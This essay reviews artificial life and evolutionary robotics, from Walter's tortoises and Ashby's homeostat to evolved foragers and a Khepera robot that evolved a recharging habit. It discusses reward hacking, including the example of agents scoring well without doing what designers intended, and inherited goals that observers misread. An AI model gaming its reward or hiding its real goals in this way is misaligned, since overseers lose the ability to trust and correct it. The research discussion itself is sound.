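# What artificial life and evolutionary robotics learned about shaping agent drives

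## Drives, fitness and learning: the terms and the early machines

Artificial life is the study of lifelike processes, such as evolution and foraging, in software or machines. In the neighbouring field of evolutionary robotics, researchers design robot controllers, and sometimes robot bodies, by repeated variation and selection instead of by hand. A controller is the program or neural network that turns an agent's sensor readings into actions. The first machines with something like needs date from the late 1940s, and evolved robot controllers followed in the early 1990s.

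A drive is an internal quantity, such as hunger, that pushes an agent to act and usually grows while a need goes unmet. A designer can build drives in, or let evolution produce whatever drives happen to help the agent survive. If the drives evolve, the designer does not choose what the agent pursues and has to find out by watching it.

### One generation of a genetic algorithm

Most evolved agents come from some version of the genetic algorithm, a method that the computer scientist John Holland set out in the 1970s. Suppose an experimenter has 100 simulated foragers. Each has a small neural network with 40 connection strengths, and a list of 40 numbers, the genome, fixes those strengths. One generation then runs like this:

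1. **Decode.** The program reads each genome and builds the corresponding network.
2. **Test.** It puts each forager into an arena with scattered food for, say, 1,000 time steps.
3. **Score.** It counts the pellets each forager ate. This count is the fitness function, the measure by which the experimenter decides which individuals to copy.
4. **Select.** It makes five copies of each of the 20 best scorers. The other 80 leave no descendants.
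5. **Mutate.** It adds small random changes to a few numbers in each copy. (Many versions also splice together the genomes of two parents.) The new 100 go back to the first step.

Nothing in this loop changes a forager's network during its life. Selection removes poor genomes and multiplies good ones, and the average score usually climbs over many generations. Only the score matters, so two foragers that eat 30 pellets each count as equals, even if one searches the arena methodically and the other just circles in a direction that happens to suit this arena. *The Genesys System* describes an early experiment of this sort, which tested whether a genetic algorithm could design neural networks for a task based on how ants follow crooked, fading odour trails.

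The experimenter can also do without the fitness score. If each forager dies when its energy reaches zero and reproduces when it meets a mate, selection still happens. Strannegård, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution and Learning in Artificial Ecosystems*, point out that such worlds need no handcrafted fitness function. Selection by survival and reproduction alone is called implicit fitness.

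### One update of reinforcement learning

While a genetic algorithm changes a population between generations, reinforcement learning changes one agent during its lifetime. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. The rule that produces the number is called the reward function.

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is a basic version. For every situation $s$ and action $a$ the agent stores an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how much reward will eventually follow. After each step it corrects one estimate:

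$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new situation, and the "max" term is the highest estimated value of any action in that situation. The discount $\gamma$ makes later reward count for less, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction.

Say a forager smells food on its left and its estimate for stepping left is 2. It steps left and gets no reward, but it is now next to the food, where its estimate for eating is 5. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the bracket comes to 0 + 4.5 − 2 = 2.5, and the estimate for stepping left rises to 2.25 because of where the step led. Over many trials, value spreads back in this way from the food to everything that predicts it. Larger systems replace the table of estimates with a neural network, or adjust the probabilities of actions directly.

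The two processes can run together. Strannegård and colleagues simulated ecosystems ranging from a single frog to a world of grass, sheep and wolves. Each animal's genotype lists its internal needs and stays fixed for life. As it lives, the animal learns a separate set of estimates for each need, so it can rate the same action as good for water and bad for energy.

### Fitness, reward, drive and goal in one forager

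Evolution and learning now both shape the invented forager. Its *fitness* is the number of pellets it has eaten by the end of its life. The experimenter's program computes that number afterwards, and the forager never has access to it. Its *reward* is +1 each time its mouth sensor registers sugar. The genome fixes that rule, and the learning update applies it after every step of the forager's life.

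Its *drive* is hunger. The agent acts to keep its energy store at a set point of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. When energy is at 0.3, the gap is 0.5 and hunger is strong; after a meal the gap shrinks. Keeping internal variables near their set points is called homeostasis, and later work on homeostatic reinforcement learning formally defines the gap as a distance. The forager's *goal* is the outcome that its behaviour reliably brings about from different starting points and around different obstacles. An observer infers the goal from behaviour, and it does not have to be written in the program.

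In an ordinary arena, all four favour finding food. If the arena also contains saccharin pellets, the four no longer agree. Eating a pellet raises reward but not energy, hunger persists, and fitness rises only if the experimenter measured it in mouthfuls rather than calories. Similarly, if all the food during evolution was green, the forager may have evolved to head for green things, and only an arena with green stones and brown food would reveal this. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores well on the fitness or reward measure without doing what its designer wanted, for example by licking one sweet stone all day.

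A designer who dislikes the result can change the selection measure, the inherited reward, or the body and environment. A new selection measure (energy at death instead of pellets eaten, for example) takes generations to have an effect, and it can only favour variations that happen to arise. A new reward acts within a single life, but the agent will learn whatever earns that reward, whether or not the designer intended it. Changes to the body or environment are easy to overlook because they alter neither the selection measure nor the reward. Walter (1953), in *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, gave an example from a light-seeking robot with one rotating photocell. He wrote that two photocells in the usual arrangement would keep the robot closer to its beam, but it would no longer explore and would lose its way of choosing between two equal lights.

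### The tortoises

That robot was one of the "tortoises" of William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol. He showed the first two, Elmer and Elsie, to the press in December 1949. It is less certain when they were built. Owen Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003) gives 1949, but also cites a newspaper report from that December saying that Elmer had been finished more than a year earlier.

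Each tortoise had two sensors (the photocell and a touch switch under the shell), two vacuum-tube amplifiers standing in for nerve cells, and two motors. In the dark, the steering motor turned the front wheel and the photocell together, so the machine looped across the floor. Moderate light stopped the turning and sped up the drive motor, which sent the tortoise towards the lamp. Bright light restarted the steering, and it veered away. A bump closed the touch switch and turned the amplifiers into an oscillator, which made the tortoise alternately turn and push until the shell swung free. While the oscillation lasted, light did not attract the machine. This override is a simple, hard-wired form of action selection, the mechanism that determines which need or behaviour controls the body at a given moment.

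Walter put a charger and a 20-watt lamp inside a hutch so that the tortoise could recharge itself. With a fresh battery, the lamp was bright enough to repel the tortoise. As the battery ran down, the amplifiers lost gain, so the same lamp had the effect of a moderate light and attracted the tortoise, even though nothing in the machine measured hunger.

There is little evidence that the tortoises went home to recharge, although popular accounts say they did and a BBC newsreel said so at the time. Holland searched the institute's archives and found photographs of Elsie entering the hutch, but no record that the whole cycle of entering, charging and leaving ever fully succeeded. Somebody had almost certainly disabled the steering for the newsreel's final run to the hutch, to get a straight path. Walter admitted that most of the machines, left alone, "would perish by the wayside". After the lamp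 set fire to the original hutch, the replacement had a lamp but no charger.

Walter's operating notes from around 1960, which Holland prints in full, describe how a tortoise on its way to a light would butt small obstacles aside. In time it cleared the floor and sometimes seemed to line the objects up neatly against the wall, as if it were tidying. Walter explained this as the interaction of elementary reflexes, and the case is still a useful caution for anyone who attributes goals to simple agents.

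### The homeostat

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had by then built a machine based on homeostasis, the homeostat. Its first successful test was in March 1948, according to the University of Illinois Archives. Ashby describes the machine in *Design for a Brain* (1952) as having four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sent the others a current proportional to its magnet's deviation from centre, so every magnet affected all the others. Depending on the wiring, the four magnets either returned to the centre after a disturbance or moved further and further from it.

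In a runaway, a magnet swung about 45 degrees off centre, which closed a relay and moved a stepping switch to a new setting. The four switches had 25 positions each, giving 390,625 combinations, and Ashby took the values from a table of random numbers. The switches kept stepping until some combination happened to be stable and no magnet reached the limit. Ashby called such a system ultrastable.

In one recorded run, Ashby reversed a connection in a single unit of the homeostat by hand, and the first new setting restored stability. He reversed it again, and the machine went through three unstable settings before the fourth held. With two units the pattern was similar. These runs demonstrate the principle on a small device, but they are not statistical evidence. Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot whose ailerons had been connected backwards. An ordinary autopilot would keep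 increasing the roll, whereas a homeostat would do so only until the deviation triggered new settings, and would then level the plane.

Ashby likened this to natural selection because unstable arrangements destroy themselves and stable ones replace them. The process closely resembles selection by implicit fitness, since nothing in the homeostat computes a score. But the homeostat has no population or inheritance, and each new setting does not depend on how well the last one worked.

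### Drive as a theory of learning

Neither machine learned what to do about a need. Psychology had a theory of that already, from Clark Hull at Yale, who set it out in his 1943 book *Principles of Behavior* and revised it as a list of eighteen postulates in 1949. In the revised version, which Hull, in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, published, an action becomes more likely in a given situation when it closely accompanies a drop in the stimulation that a need produces. Eating reduces hunger, so whatever the animal did just before eating gains strength. Hull then multiplied the parts together:

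$E = D \times V \times K \times J \times H$

Here $E$ is the tendency to act, $D$ the drive, $V$ the intensity of the stimulus, $K$ the effect of the amount of food, $J$ a penalty for delay, and $H$ the strength of the habit. Because the terms multiply, a strong habit produces no tendency to act when drive is zero. Hull put the peak of the hunger drive at about 59 hours without food, after which it falls as starvation weakens the animal. He also proposed that when two incompatible actions are both strong enough to occur, only the one stronger at that moment does.

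Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, write that drive reduction became the dominant theory of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s. Its main faults, they argue, are that it cannot explain why animals act in anticipation, sometimes moving away from a set point when they have no deficit, or why money or a light that predicts food should come to motivate anyone. Hull's list does include a corollary that neutral signals acquire reinforcing power, but it states the rule without deriving it. The Q-learning update supplies a mechanism, since it passes value back from the food to the signal. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, recounts that theories of incentive largely replaced theories of drive among psychologists, though drive ideas still surface in the neuroscience of reward.

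### From animats to language-model agents

In the 1980s Stewart Wilson combined a simulated animal with machine learning and called the result an "animat". In *Knowledge Growth in an Artificial Animal* (1986), he argued that animals surviving in real environments already show the essence of intelligence, so even simple simulations can teach us about it if they reflect an animal's survival problems. He measured how fast his animat's performance improved and how well its perception generalised, and he wanted learning mechanisms with as little built-in knowledge as possible. He cited both Walter's book on the brain and John Holland's work on genetic algorithms. Strannegård and colleagues, who follow Wilson's programme, take homeostasis to be an animat's sole goal, whereas Wilson's own summary puts more weight on learning.

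Developers use a different method to make a language-model agent, which is a large language model that acts through tools or in an environment over many steps. In pretraining, an optimiser adjusts billions of connection strengths, or weights, to make the network better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Each adjustment follows the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the weights would reduce the error fastest, so pretraining uses no population or random mutation. Fine-tuning continues the training on examples of the responses that the developers want. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks, an automatic check or a second network trained on human judgements scores the attempts, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Finally, the developers connect the model to tools and run it in a loop, usually with fixed weights,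 feeding the result of each action back in as text. The agent has no battery or hunger unless an experimenter writes one into its surroundings. Researchers disagree about how far this training resembles evolution.

We can ask four questions about any of these agents, evolved or trained: which goals emerged, as opposed to the ones the designer wrote down; how the agents' needs competed; what the agents gamed; and how controllable they were. Two needs in one body produce drive conflict whenever serving one delays or harms the other, and something has to settle it. Controllability is how reliably people could predict, redirect or stop the agents' behaviour by changing their drives, their feedback or their environment. The two early machines differ in this respect. Walter noted that swapping the photocell's connections reverses a tortoise's response to light, and nothing in the tortoise would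 change it back. When Ashby reversed a connection in the homeostat, the machine went through its settings until it had cancelled the effect of the reversal.

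## Simulated animals that inherit a sense of good and bad

Walter and Ashby chose which states their machines should maintain. An animal that learns by trial and error also needs a way to judge whether a trial went well. It could learn how to judge, but something would have to guide that learning too. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, call whatever does the judging a "motivation system" and argue that at least one must be innate to avoid an infinite regress. Evolution can supply it without anyone specifying what the animal should like, because animals whose likes lead them to starve leave no descendants.

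### A grid with plants and carnivores

David Ackley and Michael Littman built a simulated world to study this at Bellcore, the regional US telephone companies' research laboratory, and described it in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1992). Agents live on a square grid with plants to eat, carnivores that hunt them, trees to hide in and walls that injure them. Selection works by implicit fitness, meaning that agents die if they run out of energy or health and reproduce if they have enough energy.

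The paper left out many of its settings. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world as open-source software and published all their settings, which give a fair idea of how it works. The grid is 100 by 100 cells. An agent stores up to 100 units of energy and uses 0.3 per move, so a full store lasts about 330 moves. Eating a plant refills the store completely, and eating a corpse adds 50 units. An agent needs 60 units to reproduce and uses 50 of them. Each carnivore attack removes a tenth of full health. Carnivores can see six cells, while agents can see only four. Carnivores can't see an agent in a tree, but the agent can't move until it climbs down, so a hungry agent can't stay safe for long.

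Every agent has two small neural networks that receive the same 28 inputs. For each of the four directions, six inputs indicate how close the nearest wall, plant, tree, carnivore, other agent or empty cell is. Each of these inputs is 1 when the object is adjacent, falls to 0.5 when it is four cells away, and is 0 beyond that. The remaining four inputs are health, energy, whether the agent is in a tree, and a constant.

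The *evaluation network* turns these inputs into a single number that rates the agent's current situation. The *action network* turns them into two bits, which select a step north, east, south or west. Both have a single layer of connections, with 28 weights in the evaluation network and 56 in the action network. The genome specifies the evaluation weights, which stay fixed for life, and the initial action weights, which change through learning. Children inherit their parents' genes, with mutations, but nothing their parents learned.

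### One learning step

Suppose an agent has inherited positive evaluation weights for plants, and there is a plant three cells to its east. The input for "plant, east" is 0.67. The action network happens to produce "east". After the step the plant is two cells away, the input is 0.83, and the evaluation has gone up. The change in evaluation is the reward:

$r_t = E_t - E_{t-1}$

Here $E_t$ is the rating of the present situation and $E_{t-1}$ the rating one step earlier. Since $r_t$ is positive, the learning rule adjusts the action weights to make "east" more likely the next time the agent has that view. It repeats the adjustment up to 20 times, stopping early if the network produces "east" again on a new random draw. A step west would have lowered the rating, and the rule would have made "west" less likely.

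Suppose a mutation makes the plant weights negative. The learning rule works as well as before, but each step towards food lowers the evaluation, so the agent learns to avoid plants and starves.

An evaluation can go wrong in less obvious ways. A plant disappears from view when the agent eats it, so an evaluation that depended only on nearby plants would usually drop at that moment, and the agent would learn not to take the last step. The evaluation also has to give enough weight to energy. Batali and Grundy thought the problem was rather easy for evolution because the inputs include health and energy, which determine who dies and who reproduces.

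### Which populations lasted longest

Ackley and Littman compared five kinds of population: agents with both evolution and learning, agents with learning alone, agents with evolution alone, agents with fixed random networks, and agents that wandered at random. Their measure was roughly the time until a population died out, averaged over many runs. Populations with both evolution and learning lasted longest, followed closely by those with learning alone, while those with evolution alone died out much sooner.

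Learning alone did well even though those agents had random evaluation networks and could easily have learned to avoid food. One likely reason is that a useful evaluation is easier to get by chance than a useful set of actions. The evaluation network has four weights for plants, one per direction, and all four have the right sign in one random network out of 16. The action network has eight weights for plants, which must produce a different pair of bits for each direction, and all eight have the right sign in one out of 256. An agent that starts with a useful evaluation can learn the actions.

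The original paper gave no confidence intervals or statistical tests, and no learning rates, as Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo point out. They ran 4,000 trials per strategy and used the same 4,000 starting conditions for each. A trial ended when the last agent died, or at 2,000 steps. These are the results for agents with neural networks:

| Strategy | Mean survival (steps) | 95% interval | Median | Trials still running at step 2,000 |
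|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 1,060–1,091 | 888 | 479 |
| Learning alone | 1,015 | 1,001–1,029 | 844 | 347 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | 895–916 | 799 | 133 |
| Random walk | 864 | 854–874 | 766 | 132 |
| Evolution alone | 837 | 827–846 | 748 | 92 |

This supports the original ranking of the first two strategies and the finding that learning alone outlasts evolution alone. Adding evolution to learning did help, but only by 61 steps, or 6%. But it is doubtful that evolution alone helped at all in the rebuilt world, where it did worse than both a random walk and random networks that never changed. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo offer no explanation. Their world may also differ from the original in ways that matter, since they had to choose the settings that the original paper omitted.

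The 2,000-step cap hides part of the best strategies' lead in these comparisons, because it counts every surviving population as having lasted exactly 2,000 steps. It also gives evolution little time. An agent that moved at every step would use up only six full stores of energy before the cap, while some of the original runs lasted more than 3,000,000 steps. The poor result for evolution alone therefore applies to the early part of a population's history and may not hold later.

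Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also tried agents whose two networks were replaced by short lists of soft if-then rules. These agents lasted 1,277 steps on average with both evolution and learning, and 1,149 with learning alone. Even with learning alone, they lasted 74 steps longer than neural agents that had both. Over this short period, the type of controller affected survival more than evolution did.

### How learned behaviour becomes innate

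In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin suggested that learning can steer evolution even though children do not inherit what their parents learned, an idea now called the Baldwin effect. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated a deliberately extreme case. An organism has 20 possible connections in its brain, and only one of the $2^{20}$ (about a million) on-off patterns has any value. Each connection has a gene that sets it on, sets it off, or leaves it open to learning. During its life the organism tries random settings for the open connections, up to 1,000 times, and stops if it hits the right pattern. The sooner it succeeds, the more offspring it tends to have.

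Without question marks, an organism with 19 correct genes does no better than one with none, so selection can't favor partly correct genomes, and evolution without learning never solved the problem. With question marks, partly correct genomes can have an advantage. An organism with ten correct genes and ten question marks succeeds on each try with probability 1 in 1,024, which gives it about a 62% chance of success in its lifetime. A relative with 11 correct genes and nine question marks needs half as many tries on average, so it tends to leave more offspring. Over the generations, correct genes replace question marks, although no organism passes on anything it learned.

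The pressure fades towards the end because two remaining question marks require only about four tries, so some persist. Hinton and Nowlan also note that the effect matters only where evolution alone would struggle to find a solution, and they leave open how often that is true in nature.

Their organisms have to recognise the right pattern when they find it, and the simulation program does this for them. They note in a footnote that this ability must exist before the Baldwin effect can begin, so some traits that are now innate may once have been goals that ancestors pursued by learning. In Ackley and Littman's world, agents also inherit this ability, as the evaluation network.

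In one long run, Ackley and Littman tracked the genes that concern food. When a gene matters for survival, selection removes most changes to it, so it stays nearly the same across the population. Early on, the evaluation genes that made nearness to plants good were uniform in this way, while the action genes for approaching plants varied. Agents had to learn to approach food, so they depended on the right evaluation. Later, newborn agents already headed for plants, the action genes had become uniform, and the evaluation genes had begun to vary. Ackley and Littman interpreted this change as the Baldwin effect. Their evidence, a pattern of gene variation in very long runs, gives no estimate of how strong the effect is.

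In a separate experiment with about a million individuals, Ackley and Littman also let offspring inherit learned improvements directly. Kevin Kelly's 1994 book *Out of Control* reports that this method found solutions almost twice as good on the complicated test problems. Hinton and Nowlan explain that this kind of inheritance would be very hard for organisms, because they would need a way to work backwards from a change in the body to the genes that could produce it.

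### Good habits that protect bad goals

Once the right behaviour is innate, the evaluation that originally trained it can deteriorate. In what Ackley and Littman called *shielding*, a good inherited action network protects a bad inherited evaluation network from selection.

Suppose every agent in a population is born with a strong tendency to run from carnivores. In one agent, a mutation makes the evaluation rise when carnivores are near. Each time this agent escapes, its evaluation falls, and learning slightly weakens the tendency to run. If the tendency is strong enough to last until the agent has reproduced, the mutation doesn't reduce the agent's reproduction and can spread. The population may end up with agents that flee carnivores even though their evaluation networks rate carnivores as good.

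An observer who inferred this population's goals from its behaviour would get them wrong, and might not find out for a long time. The error would become apparent if agents lived longer, learned faster, or met a new kind of carnivore that required a new way of escaping. They would then have to rely on learning, which would lead them towards the carnivores.

The new trials cannot confirm or refute either effect because both appeared only in runs more than a thousand times longer. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo list these effects as a reason to run longer simulations.

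Learning can also work against selection more directly. In the simulated population of Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008), reinforcement learning can strengthen or weaken an agent's tendency to mate, so an agent can learn not to reproduce. The remedy is to have agents inherit a reward for mating.

*Out of Control* reports that Ackley tried to improve his agents by editing their genes. The most successful agents lived for up to 25,000 steps, but he noticed that they left a couple of resources unused. He edited their genomes so that they would use these resources, and the edited agents did better individually than any before them. But their populations were always smaller than the evolved ones, and although they never died out, Ackley did not expect them to last more than 300 generations. The book gives no number of runs or population counts, so this is only an anecdote. It fits a world where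 agents share a limited supply of plants, since a change that helps each agent can leave less for the others.

### Evaluations that are wrong in useful ways

Batali and Grundy wanted to know whether a motivation system could evolve without convenient inputs such as health and energy. They reduced the world to a table of 16 states and four actions. The table gives the state that follows each action, and every state has a fitness value. An agent receives only the number of its current state, in binary, and never learns any fitness values. They made three such worlds:

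- **count-flip:** each action flips one bit of the state's number, and fitness depends on how many ones the number contains.
- **mod-inc:** each action adds 0, 1, 2 or 3 to the number, and fitness depends on the remainder after division by three.
- **small-world:** each action moves the agent one to three states ahead. Fitness is +1 in states 0, 4, 8 and 12, −1 in states 1, 5, 9 and 13, and 0 in the rest.

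Batali and Grundy's simplest learning agent resembles Ackley and Littman's, with an evaluation network that is fixed for life and an action network that learns. After each action, learning makes that action more likely in the old state if the evaluation of the new state is above 0.5, and less likely otherwise. The action network gets only one bit of feedback per action, good or bad. Each population had 60 agents, and Batali and Grundy ran each combination of world and design ten times for at least 200 generations. They scored agents by average fitness over their whole lives, so time spent on mistakes counted against the learners.

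In small-world, the simplest agents reached an average fitness of 0.44 without learning, 0.58 when they learned over 100 passes through the 16 states, and 0.63 with 500 passes. The highest possible score is 0.75, because no action leads to a +1 from four of the states. Learning did not significantly improve this design in the other two worlds. Two other learning designs outperformed their innate versions only in small-world, if at all.

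Batali and Grundy explain this by a division of labour between evolution and learning. Agents inherit an evolved sense of which states are good, and learn which actions lead to them. Both tasks are fairly easy in small-world but hard in the other worlds, where an agent may do as well by inheriting the right actions directly.

In small-world, the evaluations became fairly accurate. Their correlation with true fitness reached 0.6 by generation 50 and just over 0.7 by generation 200, and more learning time did not raise it. The Baldwin effect also appeared in small-world. Learning did nothing for first-generation agents, but it clearly helped agents by generation 20. In one design, newborns of generation 400 outperformed generation 20 agents that had made 100 passes.

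Batali and Grundy also ran populations in which every newborn received random action weights, so none could inherit habits. Fitness dropped, but in agents that predict how they will evaluate the result of each action and usually choose the action with the best prediction, the evaluations became more accurate than in ordinary runs. This is good evidence for something like shielding, since selection kept the evaluations more accurate when inherited habits could not make up for their errors.

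The remaining errors followed a pattern. One agent from generation 200 in small-world has these options in state 12:

| Action | Next state | True fitness | Agent's evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | −1 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 14 | 0 | 0.745 |
| 2 | 15 | 0 | 0.000 |
| 3 | 13 | −1 | 0.005 |

A true evaluation on this scale would put a neutral state at 0.5, and only states above 0.5 count as good. The agent would get the same negative feedback for all four actions and could not learn that state 14 is better than state 13. If it chose at random, it would reach the harmful state half the time. The evolved evaluation wrongly rates state 14 as good, so the agent learns action 1 and avoids the harm. The same thing happens in states 0 and 8, where the agent overrates neutral states 2 and 10.

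The error leads to worse choices in other states. From state 7 the agent could reach state 8, worth +1, but it usually goes to the overrated state 10. From state 11 it goes to 14 when it could have reached 12. Over all 16 states, the rewards from its most likely actions total 1 before learning and 10 after, out of a possible 12. An agent with a true evaluation that always found a +1 where one was available, and chose at random in the other four states, would average 10.5. The gains and losses from the error therefore roughly cancel out in this agent.

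Batali and Grundy write that such distortions are often highly beneficial, but they base this on close study of individual agents. They did not measure how much the distortions help overall, which would have required running a population with the true fitness values built in. Their example does show that the best evaluation for an agent depends on how the agent learns, and later work on optimal reward functions develops this point.

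Agents of a third design learn to predict the next state and choose the action whose predicted result has the highest evaluation. Although they train directly on what happens, their predictions became slightly less accurate over the generations while their fitness rose. One such agent always predicts 1 as the first bit, so it treats state 0 as state 8, state 4 as state 12, and so on. This does no harm in small-world, because the two states in each pair have the same fitness, and it leaves the agent fewer states to evaluate correctly.

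Selection affects an inherited goal only through what the agent does, so the goal has to track fitness only where a mistake would change behaviour enough to reduce the number of descendants. This agent never predicts any state below 8, so its evaluations of those states have no effect, and evolution has left them inaccurate. It rates state 4, one of the four best, at 0.0016 and neutral state 6 at 0.0030. From state 3 it can reach either, and with its distorted predictions it gets to state 4 about two times in three. With perfectly accurate predictions, it would usually choose state 6.

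## The robot that evolved a recharging habit

Walter wired his tortoises so that a weak battery made the lamp attractive, but there is little evidence that this ever got one recharged. Nearly fifty years later, a robot evolved much the same arrangement and used it repeatedly. In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* (1996), Floreano and Mondada described selecting only for moving fast and avoiding walls, which produced a robot that returned to its charger just before its battery ran out.

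The robot was a Khepera, a disc 55 mm across with two wheels and eight infrared sensors that detected nearby objects. It drove around a 40 by 45 cm arena in a dark room. A tower of small lamps stood in one corner, on a black patch of floor with a radius of about 8 cm. Whenever the robot crossed the patch, the program instantly refilled its simulated battery. The experimenters simulated the battery to save time. The real one ran for 40 minutes and took another 30 to charge, and they estimated that the experiment would have lasted about six years with it.

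A full simulated battery lasted 50 steps, or about 20 seconds. An individual's life ended when the battery ran out or after 150 steps. Its controller took 12 inputs from the eight proximity sensors, two light sensors, a floor sensor and the battery level. These fed five hidden units, which also fed back into one another, so the network's response could depend on what had just happened. Two outputs drove the wheels. The genome held 102 numbers, and the network did not change during an individual's life. One physical robot tested all 100 individuals of each generation in turn and completed 240 generations in ten days.

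### Why the measure favours recharging

At each step the program computed

$\Phi = V(1 - i)$

where $V$ is the average speed of the wheels and $i$ is the reading of the most active proximity sensor, both between 0 and 1. It added up these values over the robot's life, leaving out any steps on the black patch, and divided the total by 150.

A robot that never recharges moves for 50 steps, so it can collect at most a third of what the formula allows. Floreano and Mondada put the highest fitness achievable in practice at 0.7, which makes the ceiling without recharging about 0.23. To see how selection could get from there to regular recharging, suppose that every robot earns 0.6 per step away from the patch:

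| Strategy | Steps alive | Steps that score | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spin in the middle of the arena | 50 | 50 | 0.20 |
| Cross the charger once, by accident, from step 30 to step 35 | 85 | 80 | 0.32 |
| Return twice with five steps of charge left, staying five steps each time | 150 | 140 | 0.56 |
| Sit on the charger from the start | 150 | 0 | 0 |

The accidental visit to the charger matters most here, because selection can favour it before any robot can find the charger reliably. The last row gives the reason the robots did not simply stay there.

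Recharging was therefore an *instrumental goal*, an outcome worth bringing about only because it helps with something else. Floreano and Mondada call it a sub-goal created by the agent itself. That slightly overstates the robot's role, since it never received its score and learned nothing during its life. Selection linked charging to scoring, and the robot inherited the resulting habit. Besides writing the formula, the experimenters gave the robot a battery sensor and a floor sensor and lit the corner where it could recharge, although the robot's use of these aids evolved.

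### Recording a robot like an animal

The best robot of the last generation crossed the arena at nearly full speed, turned right at every wall, and usually made three or four turns before heading for the charger. It arrived with about a tenth of its charge left, enough for about five more steps. Floreano, in a later paper, gives the remaining charge as about 2%. The robot stayed at the charger only long enough to turn around and leave.

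Floreano and Mondada borrowed their methods from the study of animal behaviour. They gave the robot a "helmet" that worked out its position from a laser, and changed one thing at a time while recording the robot's position, battery, motors and hidden units.

In one test, the researchers switched off the lamps. The robot still drove across the arena and turned at the walls, but it circled in the middle for its last 18 steps. They inferred that it normally starts its return to the charger when the battery is down to about a third. To check that the battery level changed the robot's behaviour, they later compared full and nearly empty batteries from four places equally far from the charger. From each place, the robot avoided the black patch when the battery was full and drove straight to it when the battery was at 12%.

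One of the five hidden units seemed to do two jobs, each visible in only one of two tests. While the robot moved freely, the unit's activity stayed low until the battery became critical, then rose steadily until the robot reached the charger. In the other test, the experimenters held the feedback between hidden units at its average value, put the robot down at regularly spaced points, and took one reading at each. The unit's activity then varied smoothly with position, like a map of the arena, and the map changed when the robot faced the other way. The battery level hardly affected it. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, compare this with the cells in a rat's hippocampus that fire in particular places or for particular head directions.

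This evidence is mostly correlational. Cutting all the feedback connections left the robot unable even to navigate, so the network needed them, but that result doesn't show what this one unit did. Silencing that unit alone would have been a more direct test. The analysis also covers only one network from one run.

The habit reappeared when Floreano and Mondada started again from different random weights, this time within 150 generations, though they don't say how many times they repeated the experiment. It was less robust to changes in the arena. The best robot missed the charger from a few starting positions, usually by millimetres and at worst by 3 cm, although it could reach the charger from the same positions if it was already moving. When small obstacles were present from the first generation, regular recharging never evolved. When the obstacles were added later, the best robots could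 reach the charger after almost 1,000 hours, but only from very few starting positions.

Real robots have since evolved homing much faster. *Evolutionary online behaviour learning and adaptation in real robots* reports four to eight working controllers per one-hour experiment, but the experimenters had set homing as the task.

### Moving the light

The light and the charger had always been in the same corner, so a robot would have scored the same whether it sought one or the other. In *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments*, Floreano moved the light to another corner and left the charger where it was. When its battery was low, the best robot drove to the light and searched around it until the battery was empty. Its loops were wider than usual, and Floreano thought it was probably looking for the charger's black floor. In another test, he left the light in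 place but disabled the charger. The robot drove onto the black patch and stayed there, exploring it thoroughly, until it ran out of energy.

Neither robot recovered during its life, but the population recovered when Floreano restarted evolution from generation 240 with the light in each of the three other corners in turn. Even in the two slowest cases, a robot as good as the original best evolved within 20 generations. Recovery was quickest when the light stood diagonally opposite the charger. Floreano's explanation is that changing a few weights can reverse the robot's whole internal map, so that it drives away from the light instead of towards it.

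When he put the light back after 80 generations, performance dropped only slightly, so the population had kept much of its old ability, but the average no longer improved. Floreano attributes the fast recovery to the variety that remained in the population at generation 240, and thinks further selection had reduced that variety. A designer who relies on evolution to redirect a population later may therefore have to stop selecting before the population becomes uniform.

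### Taking the fitness function away

Floreano and Mondada suggested repeating their experiment without a fitness function and copying the robots that lived longest. In their arena this would probably have produced a much duller robot, because sitting on the charger guarantees a full life of 150 steps and selection would not favour leaving it. Under this kind of implicit fitness, a robot will explore only if its surroundings make staying put a bad way to survive or reproduce.

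In *Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation in a Population of Autonomous Robotic Agents*, Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues made reproduction depend on meeting other robots. Each of 100 simulated robots broadcast its genome over a short distance. At the end of a generation, it deleted that genome and picked one at random from those it had received, so a genome spread if it made its carriers meet many robots. After 75 generations, the researchers made the robots need food. Many stalled at first, but the average energy balance soon recovered to around zero, just enough to live on. The population died out in only 3 of 100 runs, partly because a rule refilled stalled robots between generations. The researchers also ran the algorithm on 20 real robots.

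A second experiment added a "sun" that the robots could sense but that gave them no energy or other direct benefit. An expert classified a sample of the runs by hand, and in 59% of them the robots had come to gather near the sun. The sun was a useful meeting place because robots spread their genomes when they met. An observer who didn't know the rules could reasonably have concluded that the robots got energy from the light.

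Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) worked at a much larger scale in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*. Their agents live on a grid with water, energy and "biomass", the material an agent needs to build a child. An agent that has collected enough can copy itself, with small random changes to the 10,000 to 25,000 numbers in its network. Agents receive no reward or score and do not learn during their lives. In the largest world, of 1,024 by 1,024 cells, populations of agents with vision averaged about 63,000.

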